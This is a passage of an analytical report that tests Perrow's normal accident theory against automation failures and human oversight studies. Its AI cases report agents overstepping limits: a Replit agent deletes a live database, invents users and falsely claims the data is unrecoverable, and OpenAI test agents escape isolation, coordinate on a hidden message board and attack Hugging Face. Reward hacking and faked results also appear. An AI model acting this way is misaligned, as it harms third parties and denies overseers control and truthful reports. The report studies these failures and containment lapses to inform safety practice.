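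He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or people may not have been catching much. Problems may also not have shown up yet in these measures, which miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so its experience is probably more extreme than most.

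*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives weaker results from a wider comparison, covering 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as before coding agents were in use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. The fall in review at the company that He and colleagues studied therefore does not automatically happen wherever people write code with AI.

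### Relying on one supplier

An organisation also loses slack if it cannot work without its AI. If the insurer's ten clerks could decide only 200 claims a day without the model, a failure would leave 800 of each day's claims waiting. A claim can usually wait a few days, so this would be expensive but not dangerous. A hospital that relied on a model to decide which emergency patients to treat first would have much less time to deal with a failure.

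The software company shows how quickly an organisation can come to rely on such a tool. By April 2026, it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written, and most of the recorded use was of one product, Claude Code. It also shows that an organisation can change suppliers, since it dropped its developers' previous tool, Cursor, in February 2026, about seven months after Claude Code came into use. The company planned that change and had a long overlap between the tools, which a sudden outage would not allow.

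If many organisations rely on the same supplier, one failure can stop them all, as happened when the cloud provider Amazon Web Services had an outage in October 2025. Using several AI products gives little protection if they all run on the same model or in the same data centre. Even two models that make completely different mistakes could go offline together. The studies of shared errors do not measure the risk of a shared outage, because they compare models without counting how many organisations use each one.

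### Where AI adds slack

AI can also loosen coupling. Suppose a smaller insurer has ten clerks who can each decide 20 claims a day, and a storm leaves it with a backlog of 1,000. The clerks would need five days to clear it. If an AI model sorted the documents and pointed to the relevant passages, each clerk might decide 40 claims a day, and they would need only two and a half days. If the model failed, they could go back to their old pace. The insurer keeps this slack only as long as it keeps the clerks. If it dismissed half of them because the model had made them twice as fast, it would still decide 200 claims a day, but only 100 during an outage.

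AI models can also catch mistakes before they do harm. In the discount workflow, wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps stopped it from reaching the customer in 60 of them. The auditing agent from the same experiments examined 100 records and identified all 44 in which the researchers knew that a failure had occurred. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, so staff would have had many more reports to sort through. When Ma and colleagues gave the same job to a different model, Grok 4.20, it identified only 18 of the 44. But in the workflow with restricted information, the agent that passed on the specialist's answers forwarded 70 of the 73 improper disclosures. More steps make an organisation safer only if some of them compare the work with the rule or the original document.

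Developers report similar benefits in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers who do a lot of reviewing. They say AI review helps with both quality and speed. Some use it to decide which changes most need their attention, which could make up for part of the time they have lost. But surveyed developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

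Many uses of AI also remain advisory, and these need not tighten coupling. Even among the 224 organisations with AI projects, only 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code by the end of the study, although the true share was probably higher. But an advisory system protects the insurer only if the clerk opens the plumber's report.

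## Whether recorded failures of automated systems were system accidents

Researchers designed the experiments on AI agents to bring out failures, so the experiments cannot show whether automated systems fail in Perrow's way when nobody is testing for it. Recorded failures are a better guide. To compare them fairly, we can ask four questions about each:

1. Did several failures interact?
2. Was the interaction unanticipated?
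3. Could the people in charge understand it in time to prevent the harm?
4. Would ordinary care have prevented it?

In a clear system accident, the first two answers are yes and the last two are no. The first three questions come from Perrow's definition. The fourth comes from Hopkins's objection that managers usually had enough warning, and from Perrow's later view that a normal accident happens even though everyone is trying hard to be safe. "Ordinary care" means the precautions a competent organisation in the same business would have taken with what it knew at the time.

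### Two trading failures and a welfare scheme

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a leading index of US shares lost hundreds of points within minutes and regained most of them within half an hour. A joint inquiry by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission began its account with an investment firm that was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the share market, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program aimed to sell 9 percent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

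High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. For example, if the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 900 sales. If the traders then pushed the volume up to 50,000 by reselling the same contracts, the target would rise to 4,500.

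When prices fell, many other automated traders stopped trading, as their owners had intended. So few buyers and sellers remained that some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

This is close to what Perrow described. Each program followed its instructions, the harm came from how they reacted to each other, and nobody could have worked this out in the few minutes available. The fourth question is harder, because a cautious seller would have set a minimum price. The exchange also disputed the inquiry's emphasis on this one seller, whose contracts were a small share of the day's trading. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he never meant to carry out, and US prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash.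 The crash was probably a system accident, though deliberate manipulation may have made it worse.

The failure at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 looks similar at first. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, customers' orders therefore started the old function. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that stopped this function once an order was complete, so it kept trading and turned 212 orders into more than four million trades.

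The staff then made a mistake that resembles the one at Three Mile Island. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too.

At Knight, several faults combined over nine years, and nobody understood them in time. However, Knight had no rule that a second person should check an installation, and checking eight servers is a small job. Its systems also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The accident was complex, surprising and fast, but ordinary care would have prevented the loss.

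Australia's Robodebt scheme was neither complex nor fast. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a computer system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits for the second half, when she earned nothing. The system would count her as earning A$500 every fortnight and bill her for benefits she was entitled to. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

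A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised, before the Robodebt scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. Officials went ahead anyway, and the scheme continued for four years while people complained about false debts. One known defect caused the damage, and the people in charge had plenty of time to correct it. Robodebt belongs with the executive failures that Perrow described in his later work. Automation made it worse mainly by letting the government repeat the same error hundreds of thousands of times with few staff checking the results.

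### The AWS outage of October 2025

None of these three systems relied on the kind of AI that organisations now use, and neither did the system that failed at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 October 2025. But thousands of organisations depend on AWS the way an AI-dependent organisation depends on its model supplier. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the disrupted services.

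The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan for the DNS entries. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans. They ran independently in separate locations so that losing one would not stop the updates.

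Two of the Enactors, here called A and B, then got in each other's way:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and B quickly applied the newest one.
3. A reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. Its check no longer protected against this, because A had made the check before B's update.
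4. B ran its usual clean-up and deleted plans that were far out of date, including the one A had just put into use.
5. The entry for DynamoDB was now empty, and the deletion left the system in a state in which no Enactor could repair it.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Neither Enactor had broken down. The fault required at least two Enactors, so the redundancy meant to keep the service running was part of the cause, as Perrow would have expected.

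From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, no computer could make a new connection to DynamoDB at its usual address in that region. Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m. If nothing else had failed, the outage would have lasted less than three hours.

However, AWS also rents out virtual computers, and the program that manages the physical servers behind them relied on DynamoDB. Every few minutes, the program had to check each server to renew what AWS calls a lease, without which AWS could not start new virtual computers on that server. The leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many at once that its attempts expired before they finished and went back in the queue. Suppose it could renew 100 leases a minute and each attempt expired after ten minutes. It could handle a queue of 1,000, but in a queue of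 5,000 most attempts would expire before their turn. Rudolph and Repenning's model of interruptions has a similar tipping point.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines that ran the program. New virtual computers could start again by 5:28, but a backlog in another system left many of them without a working network connection. A third system, which tests equipment for faults, detected these failed connections and took working equipment out of service. The engineers switched off these automatic removals at 9:36. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began, though some databases took until the next morning to recover.

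The outage also exposed dependencies that customers could hardly have known about. Some customers in every other region could not log in to a data service because a defect sent their requests through the failed region. AWS's support website moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a subsystem gave wrong answers, when the site's designers had prepared for it to give none.

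On the first three questions, the outage fits Perrow's theory well. Several failures interacted, AWS had not foreseen the sequence, and its engineers could not understand each stage before it harmed customers. It is less clear that ordinary care would have failed. Race conditions are a familiar fault, and a common remedy is to repeat the check at the moment of the change. AWS also knew that trouble in DynamoDB could spread. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure, in September 2015, that affected other services that depended on DynamoDB.

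AWS could therefore have foreseen the general hazard and perhaps the first fault, but the whole chain would have been much harder to predict. AWS has since promised to test how the lease program recovers and to limit how much equipment the health checks can remove. These are the sort of controls Leveson recommends, because they do not require anyone to predict how the next failure will start. This is the best recent example of a system accident, although the detailed account comes from AWS, which had reason to stress how "unlikely" the interaction was.

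### AI agents that deleted things

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent what it must not do, partly in capital letters. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts that the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives on the ninth day. It also invented 4,000 users and told Lemkin that nobody could recover the deleted data, although he was able to recover it himself.

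Huang argues that each of the agent's steps seemed plausible by itself and that the harm came from the whole sequence. That is true of many long tasks, but deleting a live database is drastic at any point in a sequence. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company promised to keep the databases that developers experiment on separate from the live ones, as many software companies already did. The agent's false report about recovery is closer to Perrow's cases, because Lemkin was relying on the agent for information about damage it had done, much as the crew at Three Mile Island relied on a misleading light. But the report came after the deletion and so did not cause it. The deletion was therefore a component failure that an ordinary restriction would have prevented.

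There is less agreement about two sets of failures at Amazon. The first was a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025, which the *Financial Times* reported the following February. According to Huang, Amazon had set its engineers a target of doing at least 80 percent of each week's work with the company's AI coding tool, and weeks later the tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. The second was a series of failures in Amazon's retail business, including a roughly six-hour interruption to its shopping site in March 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes as a contributing factor.

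Amazon disputed both reports:

| | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | An AI coding tool chose to delete and recreate a live environment | An engineer had broader access than intended; the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region |
| Amazon retail, reported March 2026 | AI-assisted changes contributed to a series of outages | Only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI |

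The two accounts of the AWS interruption are compatible, since the tool may have initiated the deletion of the environment and the engineer's access may have allowed it. Amazon called this user error, which seems incomplete because the company also decided how much access the tool would inherit from its user. Perrow would probably call the interruption a component failure accident, because the public details describe one bad action and one missing restriction. There is too little evidence to classify the retail failures, since neither account of them explains how the faults developed.

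### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It had intended the agents to work separately and without access to the internet.

METR, which tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs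 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows how many opportunities the company had to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The tests continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
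| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service | Staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | The next day, OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face |
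| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the main group of models, then found one more copy running | It shut down the last copy on 29 July |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own tests. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days between the first sighting in May and the last shutdown.

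The delay occurred partly because different people held different parts of the information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They treated the outage as a fault in one service, repaired it and restarted the tests. This closely matches Turner's idea of an incubation period. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who must be told of such behaviour and who may stop a test.

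OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but it is an easy test because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and used what it learned to improve the monitors.

The evidence has other limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded to the warnings, so the account of the company's failings comes mainly from the company itself. The US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and several states have opened inquiries, but in November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues wrote that nearly everything known about the incident still came from a few documents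 and a conference talk. They also wrote that at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI had become known.

### Normal accident or poor containment

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls the agents' attack a normal accident and compares it with the Morris worm. In 1988, a student released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet, but a coding mistake made it disable thousands of machines. The essay argues that such accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and that society should treat them as a "gift" if it can learn from them.

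The essay appeared nine days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. It does not identify the failures that interacted or explain why nobody could have stopped them. Perrow's own policy for chemical plants and air traffic control was to accept accidents rather than redesign the technology, but the essay says he never considered that a society might prefer this.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), an essay by a writer on software reliability, concludes that agents can act in ways people would never have expected. The reports contain better evidence for this claim than the essay does. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other all used the same service for installing software, which gave them an unplanned way to communicate. Perrow would call this shared service a common-mode connection. Staff closed the known weaknesses in early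 July, but the agents had found new ones by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. The repairs had also cleared the message board, though nobody in charge of the repairs understood the board's importance.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": tasks that were impossible to solve, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own tasks. The first two were not rare. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model. If OpenAI gave 10,000 agents one random task each, about 2,200 would get one of these. OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent. The third was more surprising, but a team had already seen a message board in May.

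Security experts mostly blame OpenAI for the attack. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian news report, quotes four of them. Martin Boone said that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet, and Jake Williams called the attack a huge failure of control. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, adds that the attack was slow enough for someone to stop it.

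Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also think that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. They consider the wider problem unsolved because more capable agents will need better controls. They concede that their 2025 essay was too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. This concession bears on their earlier argument that companies have both the motive and the means to prevent accidents. OpenAI had a strong motive to avoid breaking into another company, and apparently had the means, but did not use them.

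The experts' case is persuasive, mainly because OpenAI had time to act. Perrow's theory requires tight coupling as well as complexity. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut the emergency water within five minutes of the first failure. OpenAI had more than six weeks between the sighting in May and the break-in. It could have seen that the tests should wait until someone had explained what the agents had already done, without having to predict what they would do next.

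In defence of OpenAI's staff, the decision of 27 June looks worse now than it did then. A test of hacking skills produces suspicious activity by design, so an alert from one may have seemed routine, just as a hot drain pipe had come to seem normal to the crew at Three Mile Island. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. This defence is much weaker for 7 July, because by then staff had found that agents had taken control of a service and created a permanent account for themselves.

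### Whether a part can have a goal

Another interpretation is that the agents did what their training had taught them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers see the attack as the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control, an outcome researchers had long feared. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended, and that models did this more often as training went on.

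The agents' records support this reading. The agents had already worked out the test's answers, but they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they obtained their answers. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because its instructions did not seem to cover attacking a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

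Failures involving an agent with a goal are hard to fit into Perrow's scheme. He wrote about parts such as valves, pumps and tired operators. He could treat their failures as combining by chance, and his reasoning about the probability of normal accidents depends on this. Such an agent tries one route after another and keeps whatever works, so a chain of failures along its route may not be a coincidence.

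A combination lock shows how much difference this makes. If the lock has five dials with 100 positions each, someone who spins them all at random has a 1 in 10 billion chance of opening it on each attempt. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief can set them one at a time and needs at most 500 attempts. Safeguards that look very strong against coincidence may be weak against an agent that can tell when it has passed one. The message board made passing them easier still, because an agent could start from the point another had reached.

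Such an agent fits more than one category in Perrow's list of things that can fail. It is equipment, because OpenAI built it and was testing it, but it also makes decisions, like an operator. For Hugging Face, it was part of the environment, like any other attacker. Leveson's theory fits such agents better, because under it any part of a system can be a controller with a mistaken picture of the situation, as the agents were with their picture of the scorer.

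Medsker and Virmani's *The accountability vacuum* (2026), an AIhub article that criticises the phrase "autonomous behavior", implies that this gives the agents' goals too much weight, because people chose those goals. The goals do not excuse OpenAI, but an organisation still has to know that a part will search for gaps, since this affects which precautions make sense. In Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), the engineering professor Daniel Alabi suggests that developers should reassess the risk whenever an agent gains a new ability during a task, not only at the start.

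A system that contains such agents can still have a system accident. The message board was an unplanned interaction between hundreds of parts, and no single agent's goal explains it. However, the theory's estimate of how often failures will combine does not apply here. It assumes that failures coincide by chance, as when a valve leaks, but these agents can seek out weaknesses, as a burglar does.

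### Selection, hindsight and the verdicts

The public hears about only an unrepresentative sample of failures. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers. Lemkin's case became known because he described it online, and Amazon's because journalists obtained internal information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. That number depends on what companies disclosed and what researchers looked for, so it is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

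System accidents can look far more common in public records than they are, because small failures are left out. Suppose a company has 1,000 failures a year, and 50 of them involve surprising interactions. Backups quickly contain most of the 950 simple failures, so only 1 percent of these become big enough to make public, compared with 20 percent of the 50. The public would learn of about ten failures of each kind and might conclude that half of all failures were system accidents, when the true share was 5 percent.

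Hindsight has the opposite effect, because it makes interactions look easier to foresee than they were. Any programmer could see that the Enactor should have repeated its check once AWS had published its account, but before the outage that check was one of many details that might have mattered. Inquiries also look for missed warnings and tend to find them. The answers on ordinary care are therefore the least certain in the table below, except for Robodebt, where the lawyers gave their advice before the scheme began.

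| Case | Several failures interacted? | Unanticipated? | Understood in time? | Would ordinary care have prevented it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | Probably a system accident |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Interacting failures, but easily preventable |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not a system accident; a known defect |
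| AWS outage, October 2025 | Yes | Mostly | No | Perhaps the first stage | System accident, on AWS's own account |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Hardly | No | No | Yes | Component failure accident |
| AWS coding tool, December 2025 | Hardly, on the public details | No | Unclear | Probably | Probably a component failure accident |
| Amazon retail, reported March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No verdict possible |
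| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Yes | In part | No, despite weeks of warning | Very probably | Complex, but not tightly coupled; mainly a failure of containment and response |

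## Whether human oversight and backups can contain AI failures

Having people who could intervene was not enough at OpenAI or Knight Capital. OpenAI had weeks to stop its agents but did not recognise the danger, and Knight Capital's staff acted within 45 minutes but made the company's losses worse. According to high reliability theory, success depends on how an organisation prepares its people. Two field studies have looked for such preparation in firms that have automated their core work.

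### A kill switch at a trading firm

*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews at 141 institutions, including trading firms, banks and regulators. Its main example is Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that used machine learning to trade futures in Chicago. Min and Borch interviewed 18 of the firm's staff, visited three times and read its internal incident reports.

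Tyler Capital's staff monitored their trading system over a network with two cables under the Atlantic. The provider kept the cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both, but in February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor did. The system's server sat near the exchange's computers in Illinois and kept trading normally. Staff could still watch it through a slower tool, but the head of trading decided this was not safe enough and used the kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. When the network came back about twelve hours later, staff checked the system and every order, and they later reviewed their response.

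Trading firms routinely use the kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler Capital used it when it could no longer see clearly what its system was doing, although it had not lost money. OpenAI was much less cautious when it restarted its tests in July 2026.

Even so, Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes to stop trading. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average, and at that rate it would have lost about $300 million in 30 minutes. Min and Borch expect that most firms would have reacted much faster to a fault in the trading itself, but conclude that firms also need automated safeguards.

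A precaution that protects one firm can also harm the market. During the Flash Crash of 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public price feed fell more than 20 seconds behind for several stocks, while its direct feed to trading firms had almost no delay. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if the two feeds disagreed. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses left fewer buyers in a falling market. The official inquiry did not consider them a dominant cause, although later researchers have argued that they were critical. Automatic orders to sell when the price falls to a set level can have a similar effect. If one firm's order to sell at $95 pushes the price down to $94, it may trigger another firm's order at $94.

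Tyler Capital agreed to let the researchers name it and hoped to set a standard for its industry, so it had reason to make a good impression. Min and Borch checked what staff told them against documents and their own observations, which makes their account of the firm's practices fairly convincing. But they did not compare the firm's losses with those of less careful firms, so they cannot say how many accidents the practices prevented. The Berkeley studies of aircraft carriers had the same weakness.

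### Analysts behind the algorithm at F-Secure

Some automated firms make too many decisions for people to check each one. *High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, 2019) examines F-Secure, a Finnish company whose software protects computers from malware. It dealt with more than a million threats on a typical day. Its main difficulty was that an algorithm cannot reliably handle situations its designers gave it no rules for, which AI researchers call the frame problem. People who write malware deliberately create such situations.

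F-Secure organised its work in three layers:

- Core: software applies detection rules automatically, and a second detection program from another company examines the same data.
- Improvement: analysts look for mistakes in customers' complaints and the software's logs, and correct the rules.
- Anticipation: researchers look for threats that nobody has reported yet, for example by setting up vulnerable servers to attract attackers and by exchanging samples with competitors.

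F-Secure's analysts test each new rule before it takes effect, and sometimes run it in a "soft" mode that reports suspicious files without blocking them. If the front-line team cannot solve a problem within an hour or two, it passes it to more expert colleagues who have more time. When attackers exploited a flaw in Flash Player that Adobe had not yet fixed, an analyst asked colleagues to block the one malicious file they knew about. This was a deliberate way to create what Perrow calls slack. If the attackers kept using the same file, the block would protect customers for a while as the company worked on a better rule.

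F-Secure could send corrections to its customers several times a day, but a bad rule would reach them just as quickly. One bad rule caused false alarms for 70 or 80 users. In July 2024, a faulty update from another security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Rapid updates therefore help a company recover from errors but also tighten the coupling between it and its customers.

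The evidence comes from 15 interviews and two half-days of observation at F-Secure, a successful company whose managers helped choose the interviewees. The company did not share figures on its performance. Its methods may also be harder to apply to a large AI model, because an analyst cannot remove one error from a neural network as cleanly as they can correct a faulty rule. The methods should transfer better to the rules that surround a model, such as a limit on payments.

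Organisations may also struggle to keep such practices while they automate. *Digital transformation in high-reliability organizations*, a long-term study of a large European utility, describes tensions between innovation and reliable operation.

### Confirming without checking

Many organisations rely on a person to confirm a machine's actions before it takes them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, shows how little this can achieve. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, recounts the case in an opinion piece for Military Times. The machine often halted with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. The machine gave six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted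 it several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

Suppose a machine halts 40 times a day and one halt in 10,000 signals danger. An operator would see a dangerous halt about once every 250 working days, after thousands of harmless ones that looked much the same.

Dickerson argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure rather than a safeguard. The Therac-25 case supports his argument, because the operators had no way to detect the software faults that caused the radiation overdoses. In a detailed investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner pointed out that earlier models had hardware locks to prevent such doses. The manufacturer had left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

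The crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had much less time. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery had also queried the aircraft's identity and received no reply. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

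The crew could have held fire, but if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. A US Defense Science Board task force later recommended giving operators more control. More control would have helped this crew only if they also had a way to tell that the classification was wrong.

### How well people catch AI errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed its tests, or code with a "silent" defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident, because they ran general checks or misread the evidence. For example, a program that calculates ages might work for every birthday in its tests but fail for people born on 29 February,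 and rerunning those tests would not reveal the mistake.

Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily help them catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, which found that people missed small but important errors when they read a long list of the agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that measured only speed and confidence would wrongly conclude that the display had improved oversight.

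The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if this took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined research on this bias. Nine studies found it and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their normal work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the result. This is a good reason not to assume that an insurer's clerks would be as careless as those online workers. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate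 when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

The amount of human checking a system needs also matters, and accuracy alone may not show it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

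If an insurer's clerks check 40 percent of claims at random and notice half the errors in them, they stop 20 percent of all errors. The insurer could double that share by checking twice as many claims or by helping the clerks notice every error. The experiments suggest the second would be hard.

### When a check helps and when it moves the blame

A human check loosens coupling if somebody has a real chance to stop an error before it spreads. That person needs enough time, information that does not come only from the system, and the power to stop it. The cases differ on all three:

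| Case | Time | Independent information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deckhand on an aircraft carrier | Usually enough to halt a landing | Can see the deck | Yes, without asking anyone |
| Tyler Capital, 2017 | Ample, because trading continued normally | A slower monitoring tool | Yes |
| Therac-25 operators | Ample | Almost none | Yes, but they had little reason to use it |
| Patriot crew, 2003 | Very little | Very little | Yes, at the risk of their own lives |
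| Officials running Robodebt | Years | Complaints and legal advice | Yes, but they kept going |

Robodebt shows that even all three are not enough if the people in charge do not want to stop.

Organisations can improve a check by changing how people do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists methods such as having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's, asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of their approvals. An insurer's clerk could type in the date from the plumber's report before seeing the model's reading. The insurer could also plant known errors in a few claims to measure how many its clerks catch. These methods take time, so an insurer that adopted them without lowering its clerks' quotas would probably get worse checks.

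Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, describes how human oversight can shift the blame for a failure instead of preventing it. A company introduces an AI coding tool and comes to expect faster work. Its developers learn the tool's typical mistakes and invent private rules, such as never letting it change the code that controls logins. These rules prevent many failures, but managers neither know about them nor allow time for them. Eventually a mistake gets through, and the managers conclude that the developer should have caught it.

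Allspaw invented this scenario to illustrate a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker had described for earlier technologies, so it does not show how often the pattern occurs. But it resembles the situation at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. If a company expects its reviewers to catch errors but will not accept the delay this causes, the reviewers mainly serve to take the blame when errors get through.

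### Limits and halts

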